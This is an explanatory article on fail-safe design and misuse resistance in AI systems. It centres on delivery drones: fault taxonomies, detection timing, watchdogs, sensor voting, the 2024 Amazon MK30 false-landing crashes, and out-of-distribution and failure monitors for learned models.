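# Fail-safe design and resistance to misuse in AI systems, from delivery drones to language models

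## What it means for an AI system to fail safely and resist misuse

Fail-safe design deals with what a machine does after something goes wrong. A well-designed machine recovers, hands its task to a person or another system, or stops, all without causing harm. Resistance to misuse is how hard it is to turn a working machine to a harmful purpose that its makers did not intend, such as use as a weapon. Both apply to AI systems, from delivery drones and driverless cars to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some policymakers now ask for the two together.

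A delivery drone with four rotors is hovering above a garden to lower a parcel when one propeller comes off. The drone loses lift at that corner and starts to tip, and there may be a child on the lawn. Within a fraction of a second, the flight software has to detect the failure and identify the rotor. It then has to choose whether to fly home on three rotors, land immediately, or cut the motors and drop. Finally, the drone has to carry out that choice with whatever control it has left, before it hits anything.

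### The vocabulary of failure

Engineers have terms for how a system responds to faults, but they use them inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that many authors never defined their terms, and that those who defined "fail-operational" did so in three different ways. The taxonomy's own definitions are based largely on ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems that can injure people when they malfunction, and most of them carry over easily to drones.

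A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part, or the whole system, fail. A frayed brake cable on a bicycle is a fault, and the failure comes when the cable snaps and the lever no longer slows the wheel. A fault can be present for months before it causes a failure. The same event can be a failure of one part and a fault in the larger system. If a drone loses a propeller, the rotor has failed, but the drone has only a fault and may still land intact.

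A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, such as a lift standing at a floor with its doors open or a delivery drone resting on clear ground with its motors off. A safe state can still carry some risk, as long as it stays within an accepted threshold. A fallback is what a system does instead of its normal task when it can no longer do that task safely, like a shop taking cash while its card terminal is down. The operating domain is the range of places, weather, speeds and traffic for which designers built and tested the system. High wind can take a chairlift outside its operating domain, so staff close it.

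A fail-safe system stops its task and moves to a defined safe condition, as when the valve on a gas cooker springs shut because the flame has gone out. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault because stopping at once would be dangerous, as when an airliner loses an engine in flight. Stolte and colleagues reserve that term for systems that keep their full performance, and call those that continue with reduced performance fail-degraded. Their example is the limp-home mode that lets a car with an engine fault continue slowly. Other engineers call any system that maintains a minimum level of service fail-operational. This looser usage suits drones better, since a quadrotor flying on three rotors always has reduced performance.

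In the taxonomy, a system has each of these properties only for a particular combination of faults, $f$. The function $o(f)$ equals 1 if the system stays safe and still does its job, 0 if it stays safe but stops doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A drone might score 0 for one lost propeller and −1 for two. A single combination that the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system, and twenty distinct faults already give more than a million combinations. A claim that a drone is fail-safe therefore covers only the faults that someone has considered.

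The label also depends on which level of the system is being considered. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system in which two motors push the same rack. If one motor develops a fault and goes slack, that motor has failed safe. Whether the steering as a whole is fail-operational or fail-degraded depends on how much force the other motor can supply.

That motor can safely go slack only because another one takes over. A robot that is balancing or holding a load may do damage by stopping, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems with physical bodies, concludes that no response is safe in every situation. Cutting a drone's motors is safe on the ground, for example, but would make it fall if it were hovering at ten metres.

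### Detect, decide, act

Whatever the fallback is, it has to finish in time. The sequence has three steps, and one inequality governs them:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{fallback}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The time to detect a fault, select a response and complete that response, including the time the machine physically needs to reach a safe state, must total less than the time from the fault to the harm. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, derives a more detailed version of this rule for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, with separate terms for sending the signal and for the actuator's response. Car engineers use the same rule. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that, under ISO 26262, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the "fault tolerant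 time interval", the span between the fault and the hazardous event. Spreading a function over many small computers adds delay to that total, while putting it all on one computer removes the added delay but creates a single point of failure.

*Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors* (Strack van Schijndel, Sun and de Visser, 2021) describes tests in which a small quadrotor deliberately threw off real propellers in flight 26 times, sometimes in wind-tunnel winds of up to 10 metres per second. The software compared each rotor's speed with the drone's actual acceleration and flagged any rotor that spun without producing thrust. It detected every loss in roughly 30 to 130 milliseconds, with no false alarms. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and 26 successes in a row are still compatible with a true miss rate of around one in ten.

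In a flight test from *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), a quadrotor hovering at 1.0 metre lost a rotor after its propeller cut into a sponge. It sank to 0.45 metres, then climbed back to its original height while spinning nearly twice a second, because a quadrotor with three working rotors can stay up only by giving up control of its heading. Most of the drop probably happened during the recovery rather than before the failure was detected. Detection took 130 milliseconds on a different drone, and an object in free fall drops only about 8 centimetres in that time, though the comparison between drones is rough.

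The right-hand side of the inequality depends on where the drone is. In the simulations of *Mid-flight Propeller Failure Detection and Control of Propeller-deficient Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a quadrotor also lost about half a metre of height after a propeller failure. Across 500 runs, there was a threshold height below which the recovery system could not switch over before the crash. Flying higher gives the system more time, but makes the impact harder if the recovery fails. These distances can't be assumed to hold for a delivery drone, which may be far heavier and have more rotors.

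One fault can also lead to several kinds of harm, each after a different delay. In the collider, a stray beam can knock a magnet out of its superconducting state before it damages any material, so Sakharov ties the available time to a specified consequence. The drone's parcel may swing into a window well before the drone reaches the ground, so a fallback fast enough to prevent the crash may be too slow to keep the parcel from hitting the window.

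Some failures happen too fast for any system to detect them and respond in time. For these, the collider relies on passive protection, blocks of absorbing material that stop a stray beam without any signal or decision. A drone's equivalents would be guards around the propellers, a light frame, or a route that avoids people.

The protection can also fail. If the program that monitors the rotors crashes, the drone may fly normally for weeks with nothing to detect the next lost propeller. Sakharov's rule is that uncertainty about whether the protection is working must count as a reason to withdraw permission to operate. This is easy to apply before takeoff, because the drone can stay on the ground. In flight, the drone has to land early, so every false alarm prevents a delivery and puts the drone down somewhere it didn't need to be.

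### When nothing is broken

A propeller coming off a drone is a familiar fault to reliability engineers, who can measure how quickly parts wear out. Software failures come from design rather than wear, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns against applying hardware safety methods wholesale to AI, because looking for random component failures does little to uncover design problems.

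Car engineers use separate standards for two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers what *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as "correct but inadequate function", where every part works as its makers intended but the result is still dangerous. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector that has lost sensitivity under ISO 26262, and mist that scatters the light on its way to a working detector under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets in condensation falls under both.

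*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a case of this kind, in which an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles and cannot predict what a pedestrian hidden behind one of them will do. This happens without any malfunction in the car, because the designers' specification left out hidden areas that might contain people. Once the designers notice the omission, they can fix it, for example by requiring training data with such areas labelled.

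Learned components, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line, have no complete specification to check for omissions. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can write down everything a component must do and then check the component against it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules can only partly define a category like "pedestrian" and examples have to supply the rest, which is why people use machine learning for the task. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out somebody in a wheelchair. Writing "person" instead helps a little, but a wide gap remains between that word and the pixels the system receives.

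Salay and Czarnecki say that the training examples cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers every possible input, of which there may be infinitely many, while a training set covers only the examples in it. Good performance on those examples doesn't establish what the model will do with the next image.

Learned models can also be wrong with high confidence, so a model's confidence score is not a reliable warning of error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, makes this point and cites emergency landing by drones as a case where designers cannot avoid the problem, because only a neural network can pick out people in the camera image. The drone over the garden may therefore detect its lost propeller in a tenth of a second and select the right fallback, but still depend on a learned model to distinguish the lawn from a child. If the model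 wrongly classifies the ground as clear grass with 99 per cent confidence, nothing triggers a second round of detection, so the detection time, the first term of the inequality, has no upper limit.

### Accident and adversary

A drone can also do harm while every part of it works and every judgement it makes is correct. Misappropriation means using a system for a harmful purpose its makers did not intend. A drone that delivers parcels can also deliver explosives, and a language model that helps a chemistry student can also help a poisoner. Such systems are called dual-use because they can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A program that checks a drone's rotor speeds and battery voltage would register a normal flight whether the drone carried a parcel or an explosive. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that dependable control cannot determine whether an objective is appropriate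 or authorised.

English has separate words for the two problems, safety and security, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes splitting the term. It defines safety as covering harm from failures, design defects, disturbances and human error, whether or not there is an attacker. This includes "foreseeable misuse", which is easy to confuse with misappropriation. For example, a customer who reaches up among spinning propellers to grab a parcel is misusing the drone in a way its designers should have expected, but does not intend to hurt anyone.

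Guarding against misuse differs from guarding against faults because attackers adapt to defences. Strengthening a drone's propeller hub does not cause it to fail in a new way, but an attacker blocked by one safeguard can look for a way around it. Engineers usually estimate the protection from independent barriers by multiplying their failure rates, so two barriers that each fail once in a thousand demands should fail together once in a million. This calculation is unreliable against an attacker, who can choose the circumstances, because the failure rates are averages over circumstances that nobody chose. Once somebody has found an input or tool that defeats the first barrier, it will fail against that person almost every time, leaving only the second barrier for protection. The attacker can also publish the method for others to use.

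Tests are also less informative about misuse than about accidental failure, because attackers can learn from earlier attempts. Ejecting twenty-six propellers helps engineers estimate what the twenty-seventh will do, but twenty-six failed break-ins provide little evidence about the next burglar, who may have read about them.

Attackers can exploit some safety measures. If a drone lands whenever it loses its satellite signal, that makes sense when the receiver has broken, but it also lets a thief underneath with a jammer force the drone down and take both it and the parcel.

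### Where the paired demand comes from

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the EU wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which list seven requirements for AI systems. One of these, technical robustness and safety, includes "ensuring a fall back plan in case something goes wrong". The group also produced a checklist that developers could apply to their own systems. More than 350 stakeholders helped pilot it before the final version appeared as the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Engineers were also developing a standard on fail-safe design, now IEEE 7009-2024, which grew out of an ethics initiative that the professional body IEEE launched in 2016, as *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) recounts.

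The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022) covers both safe failure and misuse. Its principle on fallback plans is worded much like the one in the EU guidelines, which it cites in its bibliography. It goes further by recommending that operators of AI systems define and test a fallback plan and set thresholds for acceptable results, below which the plan takes over. Operators should also assess the risks of "accidental or malicious misuse" and take preventive measures against dual use.

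These guidelines are voluntary (binding law came later), and the UAE text gives none of the specifics an engineer would need, such as a reaction time, a tolerable failure rate or a definition of a safe state. Suppose a drone usually hovers at ten metres and needs two seconds to respond to a lost propeller. In free fall it would hit the ground in about 1.4 seconds, before it could respond, yet its operator could still satisfy the text by writing a plan, rehearsing it and recording a threshold.

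The gap is wider on misuse. The UAE guidelines don't specify which adversaries a system should resist, and a measure that stops a teenager may barely delay an army workshop. They also direct the demand about dual use at operators, defined as the organisations that use a system, while the developers who design it have a duty to prevent "unintentional harm". Yet developers decide much of what makes a drone hard to convert, such as locked software or a release mechanism that fits only the company's own parcels. The guidelines' example here is DeepLocker, malware that IBM researchers built to recognise its target by face, location or voice. DeepLocker was an attack tool from the start, so it offers little guidance to a company whose delivery drone someone else wants to arm.

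## Detecting faulty sensors and components

A fallback can start only after something has detected the fault. The classical checks are older than machine learning and suit parts whose normal behaviour engineers can describe in advance. For example, a processor should finish its loop on time, and a battery should stay above a certain voltage. Learned models have no such description, so they need other detectors.

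### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that restarts a processor when its program stops responding. Applied EE's *Watchdogs & Recovery* explains that the counter runs towards a time limit and the program has to keep resetting it, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program hangs, the kicks stop and the counter reaches its limit, which triggers the restart. The critical code has to do the kicking itself, because if a separate routine does it, the loop that steers a drone can freeze without triggering a restart.

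ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for drones and other vehicles, by default switches on a watchdog, which restarts the flight computer if its software hangs. ArduPilot's *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump* warns that a restart in flight "may or may not save the vehicle". A drone that loses all thrust at 50 metres hits the ground in about 3.2 seconds, ignoring air resistance, so detecting the fault doesn't help if the computer takes longer than that to restart. Skydio's *NTO* (2025) describes a similar problem with the company's X10 drone, in which a fault could make the battery restart and cut all power in flight. Pilots might see the lights on the arms come back on as the drone rebooted during its fall, but it would probably hit the ground before it finished rebooting.

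A watchdog's restart can also cause a fault. *STM32H7 ES0445 2.3.1 watchdog reset scope on CubeOrangePlus / H7 targets*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, describes a known defect in a processor that some flight controllers use. If the watchdog restarts only one of the chip's two cores, part of the chip may lock up. The manufacturer's workaround is to restart the whole system.

Heartbeat messages apply the same idea across a network. Each component regularly broadcasts a short message, and the others treat silence as a failure. According to the *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* of MAVLink, a messaging system common in drones, components on a radio link typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the link as lost after four or five misses. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has a top cruising speed of 73 miles an hour, according to *AMZ CHICAGO Appendix E* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. At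 that speed, it would travel 130 to 160 metres before the link counted as lost. Waiting for several misses is still sensible, because radio links occasionally drop messages and a drone that turned back at every gap would complete few deliveries.

Programs can also check the age of the data they receive. Auterion's *PX4 ROS 2 Interface Library*, which gives other software access to a drone's state, includes a test of whether the latest landing message is recent enough, by default no more than half a second old. Without such a test, a program could act on a "landed" message from before takeoff while the drone was in the air.

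These checks detect when a program goes silent, so they miss one that runs on time but calculates the wrong height. That program will still reset its watchdog timer, send its heartbeats and supply fresh data.

### Readings that cannot be right

A range check raises an alarm when a reading falls outside fixed limits, so it depends on those limits being set correctly. In June 2022 a camera drone was filming the Henley Royal Regatta from 50 metres up when its low-battery warning came on. The pilot turned it back towards the landing site, but the voltage kept dropping until the drone lost control and fell onto a boat, damaging it but injuring nobody. According to the British investigators' report, reproduced in Unmanned Airspace's *UK’s AAIB publishes reports on UAS accidents*, someone had set the warning to a lower voltage than the manufacturer recommended. The check worked as configured, but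 it left too little time to land. A second measurement can help. Drone News Africa's *Amazon suspends delivery trials after drones crash* (2025) reports that after one of Amazon's drones crashed with a flat battery in 2023, the company required operators to measure the voltage themselves as a backup to the automatic monitoring.

Range checks also miss false values within the limits. The MK30 flies at up to 400 feet above the ground, so a range check on its height would reject a reading of 3,000 feet but accept a false reading of zero, because zero is correct when the drone lands.

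A plausibility check tests whether a reading is consistent with the system's other measurements. The simplest kind measures how fast readings change. If an altitude sensor reports ten times a second and the drone is descending at 5 metres per second, successive readings should differ by about half a metre. A drop from 66 metres to zero between successive readings is impossible, since even a drone in free fall would need 3.7 seconds to cover that distance.

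Some jumps in a sensor's readings are real, so designers can't discard them all. A drone's measured distance to whatever is below it, for example, will jump by several metres when the drone crosses the edge of a roof. Checking for jumps also misses errors that grow slowly.

Comparing the sensor with a physical model is more powerful. The drone's accelerometers and its last known motion predict where it should be a moment later, and the software takes the difference between that prediction and the measurement, called the residual:

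$$r = \left|\,h_{\text{measured}} - \left(h + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^{2}\right)\right|$$

Here $h$ and $v$ are the last estimates of height and vertical speed, $a$ is the vertical acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the time since those estimates. A large residual means the sensor, the model or the drone itself has a problem. Strack van Schijndel and colleagues used the same principle to detect lost propellers.

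The designer then has to choose how large a residual triggers the alarm. Suppose the noise in the readings follows a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations. About 0.27 per cent of healthy readings will exceed it, which at ten readings a second means a false alarm about every 37 seconds. If the software waits for three such readings in a row, and the noise in each is independent, false alarms fall to about one every two months of continuous flight, but detection takes another fifth of a second.

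The prediction also deteriorates quickly. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared would throw the predicted height off by 90 metres after a minute. Flight software therefore keeps correcting its estimate with readings from other sensors, often including the altitude sensor that the estimate is supposed to check. If that sensor drifts slowly enough, the estimate drifts with it and the residual stays small.

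### How an autopilot detects a landing

Landing detection combines several of these checks. PX4, another free autopilot, requires a multi-rotor drone to pass through three stages before it counts as landed. In the first, which PX4's *Land Detector Configuration* calls "ground contact", the drone must go 0.35 seconds without moving vertically or horizontally, while either using little thrust or being under command to descend. In the second stage, "maybe landed", those conditions must continue for another 0.25 seconds with no rotation and even less thrust. All of these conditions must then hold for a further 0.3 seconds before the software registers a landing. If any condition fails, the drone drops out of that stage at once.

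The thrust limit depends on how much throttle the drone needs to hover:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = T_{\text{min}} + k\,(T_{\text{hover}} - T_{\text{min}})$$

The factor $k$ is normally 0.3 in the first stage and 0.1 in the second. For a drone that hovers at 50 per cent throttle and has a minimum of 10 per cent, the limits are 22 and 14 per cent. A drone can't hover at 14 per cent throttle, so if it isn't moving, something other than its rotors must be supporting it.

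Low thrust is good evidence that the drone is on the ground until the software acts on it. Once the drone reaches "maybe landed", the controller can set the thrust to zero. Low thrust is then no longer evidence of landing, because the software caused it. Only the conditions on movement can still reveal a mistake, and PX4 has added another one, that the drone must not be in free fall. A falling drone drops about 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds and reaches nearly 3 metres per second, which is enough movement for the detector to register.

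PX4 warns that a wrong hover throttle setting can cause a false landing detection in the air. The drone then twitches as its motors turn down and immediately back up. The motors probably turn back up because the first few centimetres of falling violate the detector's condition on vertical movement, which cancels the detection.

An older copy of *Land Detector Configuration* explains that if a drone lacks the sensor for a landing condition, the PX4 software treats that condition as met, so a missing sensor makes it more likely to register a landing. PX4 partly compensates by making a drone that can measure only thrust and rotation wait 8 seconds, instead of a fraction of a second, before registering a landing.

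### Two out of three

If two sensors disagree, the system can tell that one is wrong but not which. A third sensor allows a majority vote. For a quantity like height, the software can take the middle value, so readings of 66.1, 65.8 and 0 metres give 65.8 despite the false zero.

Suppose three sensors each report whether the drone is on the ground, and each is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two sensors are wrong, with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, or if all three are, with probability $p^3$. Together these give:

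$$P_{\text{wrong}} = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If $p$ is 0.01, the vote is wrong with probability 0.0003, more than thirty times better than a single sensor. This error rate and the share of common errors used below are illustrative and do not describe any real drone.

The weak point is the word "independently". In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly independent parts together. Say that a fraction $\beta$ of each sensor's errors comes from a cause that affects all three at once. The vote gives no protection against those, and the formula becomes:

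$$P_{\text{wrong}} \approx \beta p + 3\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2 - 2\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^3$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and the independent errors only 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for some 80 per cent of it. Adding sensors barely helps:

| Arrangement | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
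|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Three out of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Better sensors don't remove the problem either. If $p$ falls to 0.001 and a tenth of errors are still shared, the total falls to about 0.0001, but the shared cause accounts for about 98 per cent of it. Almost all further improvement then has to come from making the sensors fail for different reasons.

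Three identical sensors under the same drone can fail together because they are exposed to the same rain and dust and usually run the same software. They may also share a power supply. In an account of its drone testing first published in February 2025, Amazon gives the example of one power source feeding both a component and its backup, a weakness its engineers look for and design out. Similarly, when Skydio's battery restarted, it cut power to the whole drone and to any computer that might have responded.

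Voting also treats both kinds of error alike, although their consequences can differ greatly. A drone that wrongly detects a landing while still in the air will stop its motors and fall, while one that misses a real landing will sit on the ground with its propellers turning. A designer can require all three sensors to agree before the motors stop. If each sensor errs independently with probability $p = 0.01$, this cuts the probability of a false detection to one in a million, but the drone will initially miss about 3 per cent of real landings.

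### The Pendleton crashes

Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed on 16 December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, after wrongly detecting that they had landed. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, published in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same from 183 feet (56 metres), over the taxiway. The crashes injured nobody. An MK30 weighs about 35 kilograms without a package. Ignoring air resistance, the first drone would have hit the ground at about 130 kilometres an hour.

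The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated crashes of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the board's record WPR25LA063, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the board told the New York Post the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down". The motors and their controls therefore behaved as they should after a landing. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg saw, the false readings came from the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance with pulses of light.

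Two drones crashing four minutes apart is an example of a common-cause failure in a fleet. Drones running the same software in the same place don't fail independently, so a spare aircraft doesn't protect against an error it shares with the one it replaces.

Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg describes light rain and says the NTSB found that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the board's final report records no rain in the area that day. The record that RecallCheck reproduces lists visual flying conditions, which fits either account because that category is based on visibility and cloud and can include light rain. The final report should carry more weight than documents from earlier in the investigation, though a weather station can miss a brief shower.

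In both versions, the update caused the fault, but the disagreement about rain affects how Amazon could have caught it. If rain was necessary, the new software could have passed any number of tests on dry days. If the day was dry, ordinary flights were enough to expose the problem, and a simulated landing with false lidar readings might have exposed it before any drone took off.

### The missing switches

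The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs underneath the aircraft that push in when it touches the ground. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the MK27's navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of those three sensors agreed. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that this backup might have prevented them.

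If the source is right, the old arrangement would have handled this fault easily. At 66 metres nothing presses on the prongs, so the two switches would have outvoted the lidar. The switches work by contact, and rain or dust that interferes with a light sensor doesn't push in a metal prong, so the three sensors had fewer causes of failure in common than three lidars would. However, if mud or ice had jammed both switches, they could have outvoted a working lidar.

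Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading", and its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed and validated its design. Her objection to the assumption has some merit, because nobody has flown the MK27's sensors with the faulty software, and an update can damage the voting logic as well as a sensor reading. But the MK30s fell because a false altitude reading was enough to stop the motors. A working contact switch would have contradicted that reading, and the software would only have needed to account for the contradiction.

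Nobody has publicly explained why Amazon removed the switches. Bloomberg suggests cost and weight, or a change in how the drone delivers. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, but the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet and normally lands only at Amazon's own sites. That change arguably allows a stricter landing check, in which the drone waits a few more seconds for every sensor to agree before it switches off its propellers. The wait is acceptable on a company pad with nobody nearby, but in a garden the turning propellers could injure a child or a dog.

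A shutdown is safe only in the right state, so the check on that state needs evidence that the same fault cannot corrupt. Contact switches could have supplied it, and so could a cheap barometer, which can measure the drop in air pressure of about 8 hectopascals between the ground and 66 metres up. An accelerometer would have been less useful before the shutdown, because it gives the same reading in a steady hover as on the ground. After the motors stopped, it would have shown free fall while the first drone still had more than three seconds before impact, but it is unclear whether an MK30 can restart its motors and regain control in that time.

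Amazon continued customer deliveries for a month after the December crashes, then paused them on 17 January 2025 to change the software. It said the crashes were not the primary reason and instead cited dust, which it had found could disturb an altitude sensor in Arizona and, in "extremely rare cases", produce a false altitude reading. Amazon says this never caused a safety event in service, which excludes flights at the test range. Either dust or rain can become a common cause of failure when the decision to stop the motors depends on one type of sensor.

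The Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes, including adjustments to the altitude-sensing systems, on 12 March 2025. Kudrna said that the MK30 now uses "multiple sensor inputs", so that a bad lidar reading can no longer cause an accident, but she declined to describe how the systems work. Multiple inputs are not necessarily independent, since the same dust cloud could affect two lidars. The later MK30 accidents that FLYING Magazine lists were collisions. Daleo (2026) reports in *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident’s Garage* that the most recent accident, in Michigan in November 2026, was also a collision, in which a drone struck a power line and then a garage. The absence of another reported false landing is encouraging, but without the number of flights since the change, we can't put a useful limit on how often one might happen.

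## Detecting when a learned model cannot be trusted

A barometer or a contact switch can expose a false lidar reading, but no simple sensor can detect the error when a learned model labels a lawn as clear while a child is lying on it. To catch this kind of error, engineers need a signal from the model itself or from a second model that checks it.

### Confident and wrong

An image classifier computes a score for each category it knows. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into percentages, which engineers often read as the model's confidence:

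$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for category $k$ and $p_k$ is the confidence in it. Suppose a drone's landing camera feeds a network with three categories: clear ground, person and obstacle. Scores of 8, 3 and 2 give "clear ground" 99 per cent. Scores of 1, −4 and −5 also give it 99 per cent, because only the differences between scores matter. In the second case the network may have found little evidence for any category, but the percentage does not show this. The percentages must also add up to 100, so an object that fits none of the categories still gets one of their labels. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported high-confidence predictions for images that people could not recognise. Research on unfamiliar inputs, such as *DAVIS* (2026), still cites this result.

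An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a model was trained on, so the model's past accuracy does not predict its accuracy on that input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives three examples for a traffic-sign detector designed for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model can also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose training settings that maximised the overall score. This last case is the hardest to detect because the sign may look similar to the training data.

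The distribution of inputs, which Hodge and colleagues write as $p(x)$, can drift away from the training data while $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. This happens, for example, when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. Hardware and software faults can have the same effect, as when a camera starts to blur or one program supplies a temperature in Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit.

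### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the network's highest confidence score falls below a threshold. It needs no extra model and almost no computing time. It works to the extent that wrong answers have lower confidence scores than right ones, which is often the case for blurred or ambiguous images but often isn't for unfamiliar ones.

Developers can make the percentages more accurate by calibrating them. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 90 per cent. One common method divides all the scores by a constant, which developers choose using images they kept out of training. Dividing the scores 8, 3 and 2 by two lowers the confidence from 99 to 88 per cent. The division never changes which category comes first. It corrects the model's average overconfidence on images like the ones used to choose the constant,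 but on a night-time image the corrected figure may be as misleading as the original.

An ensemble replaces one network with several, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. The software runs them all on the same image and measures how much their outputs differ. If five networks give "clear ground" confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, the average is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.27, a strong sign that the image is hard. Training pushes the networks toward similar outputs on familiar images but constrains them less on others. Running five networks takes five times the computing, which matters on a battery-powered aircraft. Because the networks share training data, they are also prone to common-cause failure, like three lidars in the same rain. If none of the training images showed a child lying under a blanket, all five may classify such a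 scene as "clear ground" with high confidence.

In a related method, robot engineers have a single controller propose many actions for the same situation and treat inconsistency among them as a warning. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors of this type with several others on robot arms. Its main measure of correctness, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it did not. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

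In one set of simulated household tasks, a monitor called STAC, which measures inconsistency between sampled actions, detected 94 per cent of failures. But it also raised an alarm in nearly four out of five successful runs, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.578. Inconsistency is often harmless, as when a robot can pick up a mug by either the handle or the rim.

### Distance from the training data

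A network converts an image into a long list of numbers, its internal features, before it produces any scores. Similar images tend to get similar features, so software can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image lies from them:

$$d(x) = \left\| \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \right\|$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the features of the new image, and $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training image. A large distance triggers the alarm. Unlike the softmax, this distance can show that an image resembles nothing in the training data.

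But distance measures novelty, which only partly overlaps with error. A bright inflatable pool may be far from every training image even though the grass beside it is safe to land on. An image of a child in a green coat may be close to many images of empty lawn, because the network never learned features that separate the two. Liu and colleagues observed the same problem in DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Its features grouped the robot's runs mainly by how the task looked, so failed and successful attempts at the same task were close together.

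Their tests also included LogpZO, which measures how far a run departs from successful ones. On the same ten simulated tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.862 with one robot controller and 0.531 with another, which is barely better than never raising an alarm. A developer who had tried it only with the first controller would have badly overestimated its accuracy with the second.

### Learning what failure looks like

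A monitor can instead learn from examples of failure. ReAP, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, does this in two stages. The first is a detector that passes the current camera images through DINOv2, compresses the result into 256 numbers and uses them to calculate a risk between 0 and 1. The developers trained it on successful and failed runs, labelling only how each run ended. The target risk was zero throughout a successful run. In a failed run of $T$ steps, it rose steadily, equalling $t/(T-1)$ at step $t$, so early images, which often still look normal, had a low target risk.

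The second stage is a predictor that also uses the robot's planned actions. It estimates what the 256 numbers will be after those actions, up to ten control steps ahead in most tests, and the detector's final layer converts that estimate into a future risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk crosses its own threshold. In one simulated run, a gripper turned too far while grasping an object. The current risk stayed below its threshold, but the future risk crossed its own. When the researchers gave the predictor actions from a different run, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665, so it was using the planned actions as well as the images.

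The simulated tests covered four combinations of controller and task set, with tasks such as putting a pot on a stove or hanging up a mug. ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.800 across the four. On a score that also rewards early alarms, it beat every rival, by up to 12.7 per cent over the best of them. Some rivals were more accurate but slower to react. With one controller, FIPER, which checks for both unfamiliar images and uncertain actions, had a balanced accuracy of 0.808 against ReAP's 0.770. However, its first alarm came on average 81 per cent of the way through a failed run, compared with 33 per cent for ReAP (a missed failure counts as 100 per cent).

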